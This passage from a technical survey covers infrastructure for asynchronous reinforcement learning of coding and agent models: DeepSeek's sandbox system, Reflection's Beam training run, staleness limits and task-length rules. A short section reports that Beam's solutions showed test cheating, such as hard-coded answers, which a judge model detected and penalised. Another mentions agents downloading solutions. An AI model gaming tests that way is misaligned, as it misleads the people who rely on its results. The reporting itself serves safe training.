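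Memory is harder to share than processor time because an idle sandbox still keeps its files and programs in memory. DSec keeps one copy of common image data for all the microVMs on a machine, which cut peak memory use by 40.2% in a test. It can also reclaim memory that a microVM no longer uses.

Images are also a problem at this scale. In one week, DeepSeek's containers and microVMs drew on more than 130 terabytes of image data, far more than one machine can store. But in samples for five programming languages, sandboxes read only 4% to 13% of the data in their images. DSec therefore leaves images on shared storage and fetches each part only when a program reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than 60 when each machine downloaded complete images first.

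### Resuming an interrupted rollout

DeepSeek's GPU cluster can stop any job to make room for a more urgent one, so a long rollout may lose its GPUs partway through. Restarting it from the beginning would waste work and bias the training data toward short rollouts, which are more likely to finish before an interruption.

Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch skews the training data toward short answers, and DeepSeek warns that training on such data makes the model more likely to write them. Suppose half of the model's attempts at a task take 10 minutes and half take 60, with a 1% chance of interruption in each minute. A 10-minute attempt has a 90% chance of finishing uninterrupted, and a 60-minute attempt has a 55% chance. Since the model may write a short answer when a long attempt is restarted, short attempts will make up 62% of those that finish instead of 50%.

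DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token to a log as soon as the model writes it. When a job has to stop, the system also saves the KV caches of unfinished rollouts, so the model can later continue from the next token. If a hardware failure destroys a cache, the model rebuilds it by reading the logged tokens. Interrupted rollouts always resume rather than restart, so half of the finished rollouts in the example would still be long.

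Restarting with the same random seed could also reproduce the original answer if the generation software always gives the same output for the same input. But the model would have to generate all the text again, which is much slower than reading it.

After an interruption, the sandbox has to resume at the same point as the text. For V4, DSec kept a log of every command and its result. When a training job restarted, DSec returned the saved results of commands that had already run instead of running them again. Without the log, a command that adds a database row, for instance, might run twice and leave two rows.

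With DeepSeek-V4.1, the lab moved the agent program out of the GPU job and onto DSec. The agent and its sandbox now stay in place when the job stops, so the job can reconnect without replaying commands.

These waiting sandboxes would still take up memory, so the training system has DSec pause them. DSec freezes a container and moves its memory to disk, or saves a microVM's state and shuts it down. The next command wakes the sandbox automatically. A paused rollout doesn't become staler while the whole training job is stopped, because the trainer isn't producing new policy versions. Huang and colleagues don't report how long a sandbox takes to wake up.

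## What Reflection's Beam run measured

Most open-weight labs publish little about how long their rollouts take or how stale their training data gets. Reflection, a US lab, reports both in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. Reflection trained it with fully asynchronous reinforcement learning for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, generating more than 100 million rollouts.

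More than 80 million of those came from the twelve production jobs. The larger total also includes preparatory runs and a later stage that merged two specialist models into one. At its largest, the system had 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation. The ratio of generation to training GPUs varied between 3.9 and 5.4. Reflection resized the trainer several times without losing its state.

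Reflection also reports 110,000 concurrent rollouts, which is probably a peak. Eighty million rollouts in four weeks is about 2,000 a minute. At that rate, keeping 110,000 running all the time would require rollouts to average 55 minutes, and most of Beam's were far shorter.

### How long the rollouts took

The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took longer than an hour. In about one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours.

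Reflection made no synchronous run, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how slow one would have been. Since 2% of rollouts took over an hour, a random batch of 256 would contain at least one of them 99% of the time. A trainer that waited for every rollout would therefore spend over an hour on almost every step.

The later merging stage used 4,096 rollouts per step. If the main run did too, its 80 million rollouts would make about 19,500 steps, or one every two minutes (fewer steps if Reflection discarded many rollouts). About one rollout in 18,000 would have taken more than six hours. A synchronous system could keep its GPUs busier by starting 110,000 rollouts at once and making many updates from them, but nearly every batch would include one that took more than six hours. The run would need about 730 batches, which would take six months at six hours each.

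That is the strictest synchronous design. Pausing the long rollouts, as Kimi does, or cutting them off would remove most of the wait.

### Deadlines and token budgets

Reflection gives each rollout a deadline that depends on its task and discards any rollout that misses it. The trainer keeps a group only if enough of its rollouts finished in time. Reflection doesn't list the deadlines, but some must be longer than six hours, since rollouts of that length reached the trainer.

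Discarding a late rollout is gentler than scoring it as a failure, because it doesn't train the model away from what it was doing. But the model can't learn from late successes either. Suppose three attempts in a group of eight would succeed, two of them after the deadline. Training then uses six attempts with one success, so it strongly reinforces the fast solution but not the two slow ones. If slow solutions are usually more careful, the model will gradually become less careful.

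Beam also has a token budget, which is set by a reasoning-effort level in each prompt. The consequence of using it up is harsher, because the rollout ends with no reward for correctness. Among equally correct rollouts, a length penalty favours the shorter ones. Moonshot's Toggle switches a budget on and off, whereas Reflection tells the model how much effort to use, so the model can learn to behave differently at each setting.

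When a solution to a software or terminal task passes the tests, a separate judge model checks it for signs of cheating, such as hard-coded answers. If the judge detects any, the rollout's correctness score drops to zero, but its length penalty still applies. Reflection updated the judge's instructions during the run as new kinds of cheating appeared in Beam's solutions.

### Changing the weights during a rollout

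Beam's trainer sends out new weights after every update, and unfinished rollouts continue with them, as in AReaL. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, introduced this technique, called an in-flight weight update. Generation pauses only to receive the new weights, then continues from the next token.

If generating a rollout takes $t_{\text{gen}}$ and one training step takes $t_{\text{train}}$, the oldest tokens are at most

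$$g_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{gen}}}{t_{\text{train}}} \right\rceil$$

versions behind when the rollout finishes. With an update every two minutes, as estimated above, the opening of a 12-minute Beam rollout would be six versions old. The opening of a six-hour rollout would be 180 versions old. In-flight updates keep the recent tokens fresh but do nothing for those early ones.

Piché and colleagues tested in-flight updates by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 128 GPUs. They compared the method with a conventional system that generates enough data for 32 updates, stops, and then makes all 32. In-flight updates reached the same reward about twice as fast. The researchers simulated the conventional system by changing the settings of their own, so its speed was partly an estimate. Having it make 64 updates from each batch would have used the GPUs better, but training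 diverged at that setting.

They also measured how useful the stale data was, using the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ are the importance weights of $N$ samples. If all the weights are 1, the result is 1. Four samples with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.57, so they are equivalent to about 2.3 fresh samples. PipelineRL's oldest tokens were staler than those of any conventional run, but its effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional system making only eight updates per batch. The age of the oldest token is therefore a poor measure of how far a whole batch has drifted.

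Several labs had adopted the technique before Beam's report. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on an earlier open model, credits the technique to AReaL and PipelineRL and calls it critical for training on long contexts.

### What happens to the KV cache

When the weights change, the KV cache still holds results computed with the old ones. AReaL throws the cache away and recomputes it immediately. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that keeps each rollout's cache through every update. The system also discards any rollout more than one update old, which limits how outdated the caches used to generate its training data can be.

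Beam combines the two. If new weights arrive while the model is generating a turn, it finishes that turn using the old cache. When the next turn begins, the system reprocesses the whole conversation with the new weights.

Suppose a rollout has 40,000 tokens of history when version 11 replaces version 10 while the model is generating a tool call. Version 11 generates the rest of the call using version 10's cached results, a mixture that no single version of the model would reproduce. The tool then returns 3,000 tokens. Without the weight change, the system would have to read only those 3,000 tokens, but now it has to reread the history too, about 43,000 tokens in total.

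Waiting for the turn to end saves a lot of computation when tools are slow. During an hour-long test run, about 30 updates might arrive, but Beam reprocesses the conversation only once, after the test finishes. A rollout with many quick turns benefits less because almost every update requires reprocessing the full conversation. The mixed tokens shouldn't distort the importance ratios as long as the trainer uses the probabilities recorded when the model generated those tokens.

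Bai and colleagues' version of slime also pauses unfinished rollouts during a weight update and resumes them from the same point under the new policy. Beam's servers fetch the weights directly from the trainer's memory, or from another server that already has them, and check them before use. An update takes 12 seconds. The servers switch to the new weights at slightly different times, so Beam records which policy version generated each token.

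### Replaying expert choices

Each token in Beam passes through 49 layers with 256 experts each, and a small router in each layer picks eight experts to process it. Tiny numerical differences between the generation and training software can change which experts the router picks and therefore the token's probability.

Like slime, Beam's system therefore records the experts chosen during generation and makes the trainer use the same ones. These records are fairly small. Each choice among 256 experts fits in one byte, so each token needs $49 \times 8 = 392$ bytes, and a rollout of 100,000 tokens needs about 39 megabytes. The trainer still recomputes the weight given to each expert's output, so the weights reflect the current policy.

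Reflection also froze the routers throughout reinforcement learning. Their choices could still change, because updates to the rest of the model change the routers' inputs. The system therefore replays the recorded choices when it reprocesses a conversation after a weight update. This is a compromise, since the new weights process the text using the old routing choices.

### Replaying the set of possible tokens

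A model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including thousands that make no sense in context. If these unlikely tokens have a combined probability of 1%, a rollout of 10,000 tokens will contain about 100 of them, and one in the wrong place can break a tool call. Beam uses nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 99% and ignores the rest.

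This creates a mismatch with the trainer. Suppose the model gives `pytest` a probability of 0.70, `python` 0.29, and everything else 0.01. Generation samples only from the first two, so it picks `pytest` with probability 0.70/0.99, or 0.707. A trainer using the full vocabulary would compute 0.70, and the ratio would be 0.99 even with identical weights.

Reflection fixes this by recording the set of tokens that generation could choose from, $\mathcal{N}_t$. The trainer then calculates

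$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid \mathcal{N}_t) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}_t} \pi_\theta(v)}$$

which gives 0.707 again, so the ratio is exactly 1.

One drawback is that the ratio doesn't reflect changes outside the set. If later updates moved the probabilities to 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10, the total probability of the other tokens would be ten times as high. But 0.63/0.90 is 0.70, so the ratio would still be 0.99. The update also gives those other tokens no direct training signal. Nucleus sampling keeps most of them out of new rollouts, although a token that became likely enough would enter the set and start to receive that signal.

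### How stale the data was

Beam's trainer learned from tokens that were, on average, five policy versions old. Unlike GLM-5, which discarded rollouts that had passed through too many versions, Beam had no fixed limit on staleness, and its only hard cut-off was the deadline. The system controls how many new rollouts may start, and Reflection raised that number when the trainer was waiting for data and lowered it when finished rollouts piled up or got too old.

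Reflection split the staleness into four parts: version differences within a rollout, between rollouts in the same group, between groups for the same task, and the remaining delay before training. Differences between rollouts in the same group were the largest part in the eleven jobs that recorded the split. The published chart shows only relative sizes, not how many of the five versions this part accounts for. The result supports the reasoning behind GLM-5.2's single rollouts, which remove this part completely.

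Reflection measured the divergence between the policy that generated the tokens and the one being trained, which is zero when the two give identical probabilities. A lag of five versions between them made little difference to the average token.

| | Divergence per token |
|---|---|
| Just after a restart, with fresh rollouts | 0.000087 |
| Normal running (median) | 0.00022 |

The first row isn't zero because the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities even after replaying the experts and token sets. This mismatch is about 40% as large as the normal divergence, so staleness probably causes somewhat more than half of the normal divergence. In normal running, a token's log-probability differed by 0.0085 on average, which corresponds to an importance ratio within about 1% of 1.

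This makes staleness look less dangerous than the version counts do. In AReaL's tests, ordinary PPO did badly with a staleness limit of four versions. But the difference between two versions depends on the size of the updates, so five small updates can change a policy less than one large one. Version counts from different labs therefore aren't really comparable, and it would help if more labs published divergences.

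An average can also hide the tokens that harm training the most. If one token in 10,000 had a ratio of 8, it would add only 0.0002 to the average difference of 0.0085. The six-hour rollouts, which should be by far the stalest, are also too rare to affect the average much. Reflection calls its training method "GRPO-style" but doesn't explain how it limits extreme ratios.

Training was nevertheless stable. The 99th percentile of gradient size was less than twice the median. Response lengths changed mainly when Reflection changed the mix of tasks, and in the second half of the run the median length varied by less than 5% between those changes. Lengths showed no sign of the runaway growth that Hu and colleagues saw when they averaged over tokens.

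### Why reading stayed expensive

Beam's generation servers had more than 94% of the text they needed in their KV caches. Even so, for much of the run they had to process more uncached input tokens than they generated.

Agents send their whole history with every turn, so even a small percentage of cache misses adds up. For example, a rollout with 100 turns and an average history of 50,000 tokens submits 5 million tokens in total. If 94% are in the cache, the servers still have to read the other 300,000, six times the 50,000 tokens the model writes at 500 per turn.

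Most of the remaining reading is necessary, because the model has to read everything once. In the earlier GLM-5 example, with 40 turns of 500 tokens each, even a perfect cache would have a hit rate of only 95%. Weight updates add more reading because they force the servers to reread whole conversations. Reflection cautions that token counts don't measure how much computation reading takes compared with writing.

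Reading can also delay writing, because each server spreads its experts over many GPUs. When one GPU processes a long test log, the others may have to wait for it before they can write their next tokens. GLM-5 avoids this by reading and writing on separate servers. Beam does both on the same servers but groups the reading into short waves, with uninterrupted writing in between. It holds back a request for at most 64 passes through the model.

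In tests before the main run, adding concurrent rollouts beyond what the servers could handle slowed each rollout without increasing total output. On a long task, the slowdown also means the policy is updated more times before the rollout finishes.

### The sandbox fleet

Beam's 2,000 rollouts a minute are about 33 per second. Mathematics problems may not need a sandbox, but many coding tasks need two, one of them for grading. Reflection found that a single Kubernetes cluster couldn't handle the rate of new sandboxes, so it spread them across more than 20 clusters in four regions, using two cloud providers.

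A gateway decides where each sandbox goes. It rules out clusters that are unhealthy, under maintenance or reserved for other work, then ranks the rest using a fixed formula based on the task and its image. It picks the highest-ranked cluster with enough room. All the attempts at a task therefore tend to go to the same cluster, where the image may already be available. If that cluster fills up, the next attempts go elsewhere. The chosen cluster can still refuse a sandbox, in which case the gateway tries another cluster.

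This could save a lot of downloading when a group starts many rollouts from one image, but Reflection hasn't measured how much it raises cache reuse. Task images share lower layers, such as the operating system and programming tools, and each machine also avoids downloads by keeping the most common ones ready. Like DeepSeek's DSec, the system fetches other parts of an image only when a program reads them. Sandboxes start faster as a result, but some commands have to wait for files.

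Some tasks run several containers inside one sandbox, for example a database next to the agent's own container. Reflection stores the images for these extra containers on the host machine and shares them with its sandboxes as read-only files, so the sandboxes don't each have to download the images and throw them away afterwards.

Reflection originally isolated all its sandboxes with gVisor, software that stands between a container and the machine's operating system. As tasks became more complicated, more of them ran into missing Linux features or subtle bugs, so a model could fail a task even if its solution would work on a normal machine. Reflection moved those tasks to microVMs, which behave more like ordinary Linux.

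**Network access.** Qwen blocked certain commands to stop its agents from downloading solutions. Reflection also wants to keep agents from overloading other people's websites. It checks the network traffic instead of the commands, so it doesn't matter how the agent phrases them. Each sandbox has a filter that can allow, refuse, or redirect a connection. For example, the filter can redirect a package request to an internal copy of the package registry, which may be a snapshot Reflection chose. The system can also inspect encrypted traffic, except from programs that accept only one particular certificate.

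### Failures and lost rollouts

Reflection recorded 99 failures in the GPU deployment for this run, or about one every seven hours if they cover the full four weeks. Automatic recovery resolved 89 of them. Engineers fixed two more after automatic recovery failed, and recovery was interrupted in another seven. The records don't show who or what restored service in the remaining case. These figures don't measure how often sandboxes failed.

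When a generation server fails, the rest of the run continues. The scheduler moves the server's work to healthy machines, and the interrupted rollouts restart from their original prompts. In principle, these restarts create the bias toward short rollouts that DeepSeek set out to avoid. The bias is probably slight, because a single server failure affects only a small part of the fleet.

Trainer failures probably matter more. They made up about 16% of the total, or one every 42 hours, and each forced the whole job to restart from its last checkpoint. Reflection saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps, so the trainer lost very little of its own progress, but work that had run ahead of the checkpoint could be lost. If each restart lost all unfinished rollouts, a 12-minute rollout would have had a 0.5% chance of being lost to a trainer failure, and a six-hour rollout a 13% chance. Reflection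 doesn't report how many long rollouts it lost this way.

Even finished rollouts could be lost, because they stayed on the generation machines until the trainer collected them. The system copied some to the trainer early to reduce this risk, but one fault that took down several racks still destroyed about 7% of the groups in a batch.

Long rollouts also caused memory failures. Occasionally the router sent most of a rollout's tokens to the same few experts, and the GPUs holding those experts ran out of memory even though the sequence was within the length limit. Some of these rollouts contained repeated text. In another case, the problem began after the mix of tasks changed.

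Reflection calculates that 77.0% of total pretraining time went into steps that counted toward the final model. It gives no such figure for reinforcement learning and doesn't report how often the trainer had to wait for rollouts, so it's hard to judge how well the asynchronous design kept those 10,500 GPUs busy.

### What Beam gained

Beam's scores rose throughout the run on benchmarks that Reflection kept out of the training data. Its first-attempt solve rate on DeepSWE, a set of original software-engineering tasks, rose from 35% when the run was 79% complete to 41% at the end. Reflection added harder software tasks between those two measurements, so the gain may be due as much to the new tasks as to the extra training. The share of competitive-programming training problems that Beam could solve reliably rose from roughly 10% to 70%.

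Some skills carried over to tasks the model hadn't been trained on. Beam's score on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark, rose from 50.1% to 57.9% between 27% and 83% of the way through the run, when training included no search tasks. For most of that time, Reflection trained Beam first on only mathematics, science and competitive programming, then on only software engineering. Scores in the subjects left out stayed about level or rose.

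After reinforcement learning, Beam also matched its earlier scores with shorter answers, and it gained more from higher effort settings. The length penalty is a likely reason for the shorter answers.

The released model, which combines this specialist with one trained for conversation and safety, scored 43.3% on the newer version of DeepSWE. GLM-5.2 scored 44.0% and Kimi K3 scored 68.0%, but both use far more parameters per token than Beam. A very large asynchronous run was therefore not enough for Beam to match the best open models, and Reflection presents efficiency as Beam's main advantage.

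## How these systems limit the length of training tasks

Half of Beam's rollouts took about 12 minutes or less, but the longest took more than six hours. The training systems may explain part of that gap, since labs have different rules for rollouts that run too long, and each rule changes what the model learns. Labs also have reasons unrelated to their systems for preferring short tasks.

### The limits each lab reports

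The table covers training on agent tasks. "Unpublished" means that the lab has described its training but not given this detail.

| Model | Synchronous? | Token limit | Turn limit | Time limit | Over-long rollouts | Reported concurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Yes, with pauses | Varies by task; values unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Paused until the next iteration; cut off and penalized if over the total token budget | 10,000 sandboxes (K2); 100,000 agent tasks (K2.5) |
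| GLM-5 | No | Unpublished | Unpublished | Follows from the staleness limit; value unpublished | Dropped once the oldest tokens are too stale | More than 1,000 rollouts |
| GLM-5.2 | No | Unpublished; 128,000 in smaller tests | Unpublished; 300 in smaller tests | Unpublished | Unpublished, except that the trainer ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much | Unpublished |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | No | 200,000 tokens of context | Unpublished | Unpublished | No cut-off published; slower rollouts earn less | Unpublished |
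| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Unpublished | Unpublished | Exists; value unpublished | Unpublished | Penalized | Unpublished; 20,000 environments for the earlier Qwen3-Coder |
| Beam | No | Depends on the effort level; values unpublished | Unpublished | Depends on the task; values unpublished | Discarded after the deadline; no reward for correctness if tokens run out | 110,000 rollouts |

No lab gives a time limit in minutes for rollouts in its main run. The closest figure comes from experiments at JD.com, where Bai and colleagues stopped coding rollouts after an hour.

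The task determines which limit a rollout reaches first. Hou and colleagues allowed 300 turns and 128,000 tokens in their coding tests, so a rollout that used every turn could average only 427 tokens per turn, including tool output. An agent that reads long files and test logs would run out of tokens well before it ran out of turns. While an agent waits for an hour-long test, it uses almost no tokens or turns, so only a limit on time or staleness would stop it.

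### How a staleness limit becomes a time limit

GLM-5's trainer drops a rollout if its oldest tokens are more than $\tau$ versions behind the current policy. Suppose a new version appears every $u$ minutes, and a rollout starts $s$ minutes after the latest one. The first version that makes the rollout too old appears $(\tau+1)u$ minutes after the version it started with. If the rollout takes $d$ minutes and then waits $q$ minutes for the trainer, the trainer can use it only if

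$$d + q < (\tau+1)u - s$$

The trainer cannot use a rollout that lasts longer than $(\tau+1)u$ minutes, even if there is no wait and the rollout starts right after a new version appears. With $u = 10$ and $\tau = 5$, that limit is 60 minutes. A rollout that starts just before the next version appears has only 50 minutes, and a 55-minute rollout that starts at a random time has an even chance of arriving in time. A task with an hour-long test suite would never fit, because the model also needs time to write the code.

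| Minutes between versions | Staleness limit $\tau$ | Longest rollout that always arrives in time | Longest that ever does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 | 55 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 5 | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |

Training twice as fast therefore halves the maximum length of a usable task, unless the lab also raises the staleness limit. A lab that doubles its training speed by adding GPUs could lose all its rollouts between 30 and 60 minutes long without changing any setting for task length.

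The last row uses the two-minute interval estimated earlier for Beam. A limit of five versions would have discarded about half of Beam's rollouts, and keeping its six-hour rollouts would have required a limit of about 180. The calculation isn't possible for GLM-5 because Zhipu publishes neither $\tau$ nor the time between versions.

Training on groups of rollouts limits task length further. All eight rollouts in a GRPO group start at about the same time, so if the trainer has to wait 65 minutes for the slowest, the seven that finished earlier are also too old to use by then. Updating the weights partway through a rollout doesn't help, because the age limit applies to the rollout's oldest token.

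Reusing old data can also leave long rollouts less time to finish. In *ReFlow*, Tian and colleagues fill incomplete batches with rollouts already used for training, so the trainer can keep updating the model while long rollouts finish. This and other changes raised throughput by up to 2.06 times. But the extra updates produce new model versions sooner, so long rollouts would reach a fixed staleness limit earlier.

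The version count is also a crude measure of how much the policy has changed, as Beam's divergence figures suggest, so an hour-old rollout may still be usable after many small updates. A limit on measured drift, like FlashREINFORCE's, would account for this. Ignoring single tokens, as GLM-5.2's training method does, would also help, because a long rollout can then lose some of its opening and still be useful.

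### What the model learns from each rule

Systems can penalize over-long rollouts, discard them, or pause them and finish them later. The effect of each rule follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. The example below is a calculation, not an experimental result.

For example, a group of eight attempts at a bug fix might include four that make a quick edit, one of which passes the tests. The other four first reproduce the bug and run the full test suite, which takes them past the limit, but three would pass if they could finish. The table shows the total advantage for each approach. A positive total means training makes the approach more likely overall.

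| Rule for the four slow attempts | Total for quick edits | Total for slow attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, finish later and score normally | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Discard | 0 | No signal |
| Score as failures | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Give a reward of −0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Pausing teaches the model that the careful approach works better, whereas a penalty teaches it the opposite from the same eight attempts. Scoring over-long attempts as failures, which is roughly what Beam's token budget does, has a milder version of the penalty's effect. Forge's reward for speed also favours quick attempts, but a slow success can still earn a good reward if the weight on speed is small.

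Discarding slow attempts prevents the model from learning from the ones that succeed, as Beam's deadlines do, even though discarding looks neutral in the table. The effect across tasks may be larger, because if a bug can only be fixed slowly, every successful attempt is discarded, and the task either produces groups containing only failures or drops out of training.

Pausing keeps the long successes, but their early tokens are stale when they reach the trainer. If the trainer ignores tokens whose probabilities have changed too much, part of the learning signal from the +1.0 is lost, probably mostly for the opening decisions. Still, pausing seems the best of the three options for a lab that wants its model to work carefully for hours, provided the trainer corrects for staleness.

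No published experiment compares all three rules on the same agent tasks, but some results support parts of the argument. Moonshot found that models trained under strict token budgets kept their reasoning short even when they were later allowed more tokens. Limits on turns seem to have a similar effect. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes agents trained on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns. Those trained with a short limit often stopped too early in evaluation, even though they were allowed many more turns.

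The closest evidence on pausing is still Qin and colleagues' test on reasoning tasks, in which partial rollouts did worse than synchronous training. The partial rollouts were apparently not corrected for staleness.

### Other reasons why training tasks are short

Beam's system accepted six-hour rollouts and had no staleness limit, yet only about 2% of its rollouts took longer than an hour. The deadlines may partly explain this, as Reflection doesn't say how many rollouts missed them. But response lengths shifted mainly when Reflection changed the mix of tasks, so the choice of tasks probably mattered more than the system.

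**Long tasks with reliable checks are scarce.** Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection found that vendors' tasks were good but expensive, and that open-source tasks needed heavy filtering. It kept a terminal task only if the known solution passed the task's test all five times and an empty solution failed all five times. If a test takes an hour, those ten runs alone take ten hours of sandbox time.

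Long tasks are also harder to specify. Reflection used AI agents to look for correct solutions that the tests would reject and wrong ones that they would accept, and larger tasks allow more of both. But labs can create some longer tasks from existing code. Reflection had an agent remove a substantial feature from a working project, sometimes across many files, and then asked Beam to rebuild it. The original code shows that the task is solvable, and hidden tests check the result.

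This method only works where software can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a research direction. Many of the longest tasks people do are like this.

Suppose a model gets a single reward for a whole task, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The model will complete a 50-step task 7.7% of the time, so about 47% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. It will complete a 100-step task 0.6% of the time, and less than 5% of groups will contain a success. Every attempt in the other groups fails, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

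Filtering by difficulty removes many long tasks before training starts. Reflection rejects tasks on which all or nearly all attempts fail, and Alibaba's MegaFlow removed tasks the model never solved. These filters improve the average group, but they limit the length of training tasks to what the model can already do.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) tests this explanation by training Qwen3 models with GRPO on bundles of arithmetic puzzles. One version gives a reward only if every puzzle is right, while another rewards each turn for reaching a known intermediate result. The gap between them grew exponentially with the number of puzzles. Giving partial credit only at the end helped less because, according to the paper's analysis, its signal-to-noise ratio falls with the square root of the task's length, so a task four times as long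 has half the ratio.

However, the puzzles are independent of each other, and their known structure provides the correct intermediate results. A real software project rarely has a list of correct steps. A value model like the one used for GLM-5.2 is meant to estimate progress without one.

A single long rollout uses little GPU time and adds little in cloud machine costs. If Beam's peak figures occurred at the same time, 8,576 generation GPUs served 110,000 rollouts, or nearly 13 per GPU. A six-hour rollout would then use about half a GPU-hour of generation, and a group of eight would use less than four GPU-hours. At MegaFlow's prices, six hours on a cloud machine would add about $1.80 per rollout.

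The capacity used for one long rollout could instead produce thirty 12-minute rollouts with thirty rewards, and those rewards would be more informative if the short tasks had success rates closer to half. This is a strong reason to keep long tasks a minority, though not to exclude them. It is weakest for tasks that are long because of slow tools, since a rollout uses little GPU time while it waits.

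Context length alone no longer explains why most training tasks are short, though it was a better explanation in 2025. GLM-5 handles about 200,000 tokens, and Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 handles a million. Long contexts can still make a model perform worse. *GLM-5* reports that accuracy on web searches fell substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens. Replacing all but the last five tool results with a short note raised GLM-5's score on BrowseComp from 55.3% to 62.0%. An agent that manages its history this way can keep working for much longer than its context length would suggest. Context length also never explained why labs would avoid a task that involves little text but includes an hour-long test.

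### Experiments with longer training tasks

A lab could accept short training tasks if the model's skills carried over to longer ones. A few experiments have tested this by varying the length of training tasks, mostly with small models and artificial tasks.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports the clearest failure. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on examples of four-step workflows, then tested it on longer ones. The last column shows how often the model chose the right action after the fourth step when all earlier steps had been done correctly for it.

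| Steps in the task | Success before training | Success after four-step training | Accuracy per step after the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 100% | Not applicable |
| 8 | 0% | 25% | 68.8% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 50.4% |

The per-step accuracies in the last column nearly explain the results. If the model gets the first four steps right, it needs four more correct steps on an eight-step task, and $0.688^4$ is 22%, close to the 25% measured. For 16 steps, $0.504^{12}$ is about 0.03%. The model therefore failed more often on longer tasks both because they had more steps and because it became less accurate at each step beyond the length it was trained on.

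Training directly on longer workflows improved the results, but this was supervised training, in which the model copies correct examples. The longer workflows also contained more and larger files, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having more to read.

In *h1* (2025), which links grade-school mathematics problems into chains, reinforcement learning on shorter chains improved accuracy on longer ones. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.70% to 15.55%, and training on up to four raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.57% to 9.23%. These gains are modest, but they make the next stage of training possible. For chains of four, the share of groups of eight attempts that contain a success rises from about 43% to about 74%.

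Before training, the model solved 82.79% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 47% of four-problem chains, but its actual accuracy was far lower. Handling a long chain therefore seems to be partly a separate skill that requires its own training.

Training on longer rollouts also helped in *From Player to Master* (2026), where a model learns to keep useful notes while an agent plays a series of games. Models trained on five-turn rollouts did better over extended play than models trained on two-turn rollouts, and the gap widened as the games went on.

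But a longer training horizon doesn't always produce a better agent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained at horizons from 4K to 16K, presumably measured in tokens. Agents trained at 4K gave up too early. Those trained at 16K were the best at recovering from errors, but they often kept working after they had solved the task and sometimes broke a correct solution. On one task in the Vim text editor, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23.1. Eight attempts are too few to trust the difference in success, but the 16K agent also tended to take longer across the whole test, where 81% of its successful runs finished within 20 rounds, compared with 89% for the 8K agent.

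Long limits can also slow learning at the start. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, agents trained with a limit of 20 turns learned much more slowly than those with shorter limits, because it was harder to tell which actions deserved credit. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports that a fixed limit of 75 turns gave a web-research agent little benefit early in training, because once the agent had lost track of the question, the rest of the rollout was mostly useless.

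Both projects instead raise the limit as the model improves. *KLong* (2026) does this with a limit on clock time, for research tasks that can take more than 12 hours. It treats complete rollouts of that length as impractical for reinforcement learning, so it cuts them off, splits them into parts, and raises the time limit in stages. Short tasks may therefore be sensible early in training, but the experiments give much less support for keeping tasks short until the end.

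### How long a task open-weight models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long a human expert takes, rather than by the turns, tokens and clock time used so far. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically work several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. A 12-minute rollout in Beam's training may therefore correspond to about an hour of human work.

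As of May 2026, the last open-weight model METR had added was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. A commenter in the forum discussion *how far behind are open models* puts its time horizon at 58 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about nine months earlier. Those figures use METR's original set of tasks. Forum user louismegatron notes that METR's results on the later version, used in early 2026, included no Chinese models. An earlier METR evaluation found a similar gap, in which DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed about as well as the best models of late 2024.

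The best closed models have since moved far ahead of that. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), evaluates public models on a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

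These figures allow a rough estimate for open-weight models in November 2026. If they trail the frontier by $m$ months and a work week is 40 hours, their horizon is

$$40 \times 2^{-m/3.6} \text{ hours}$$

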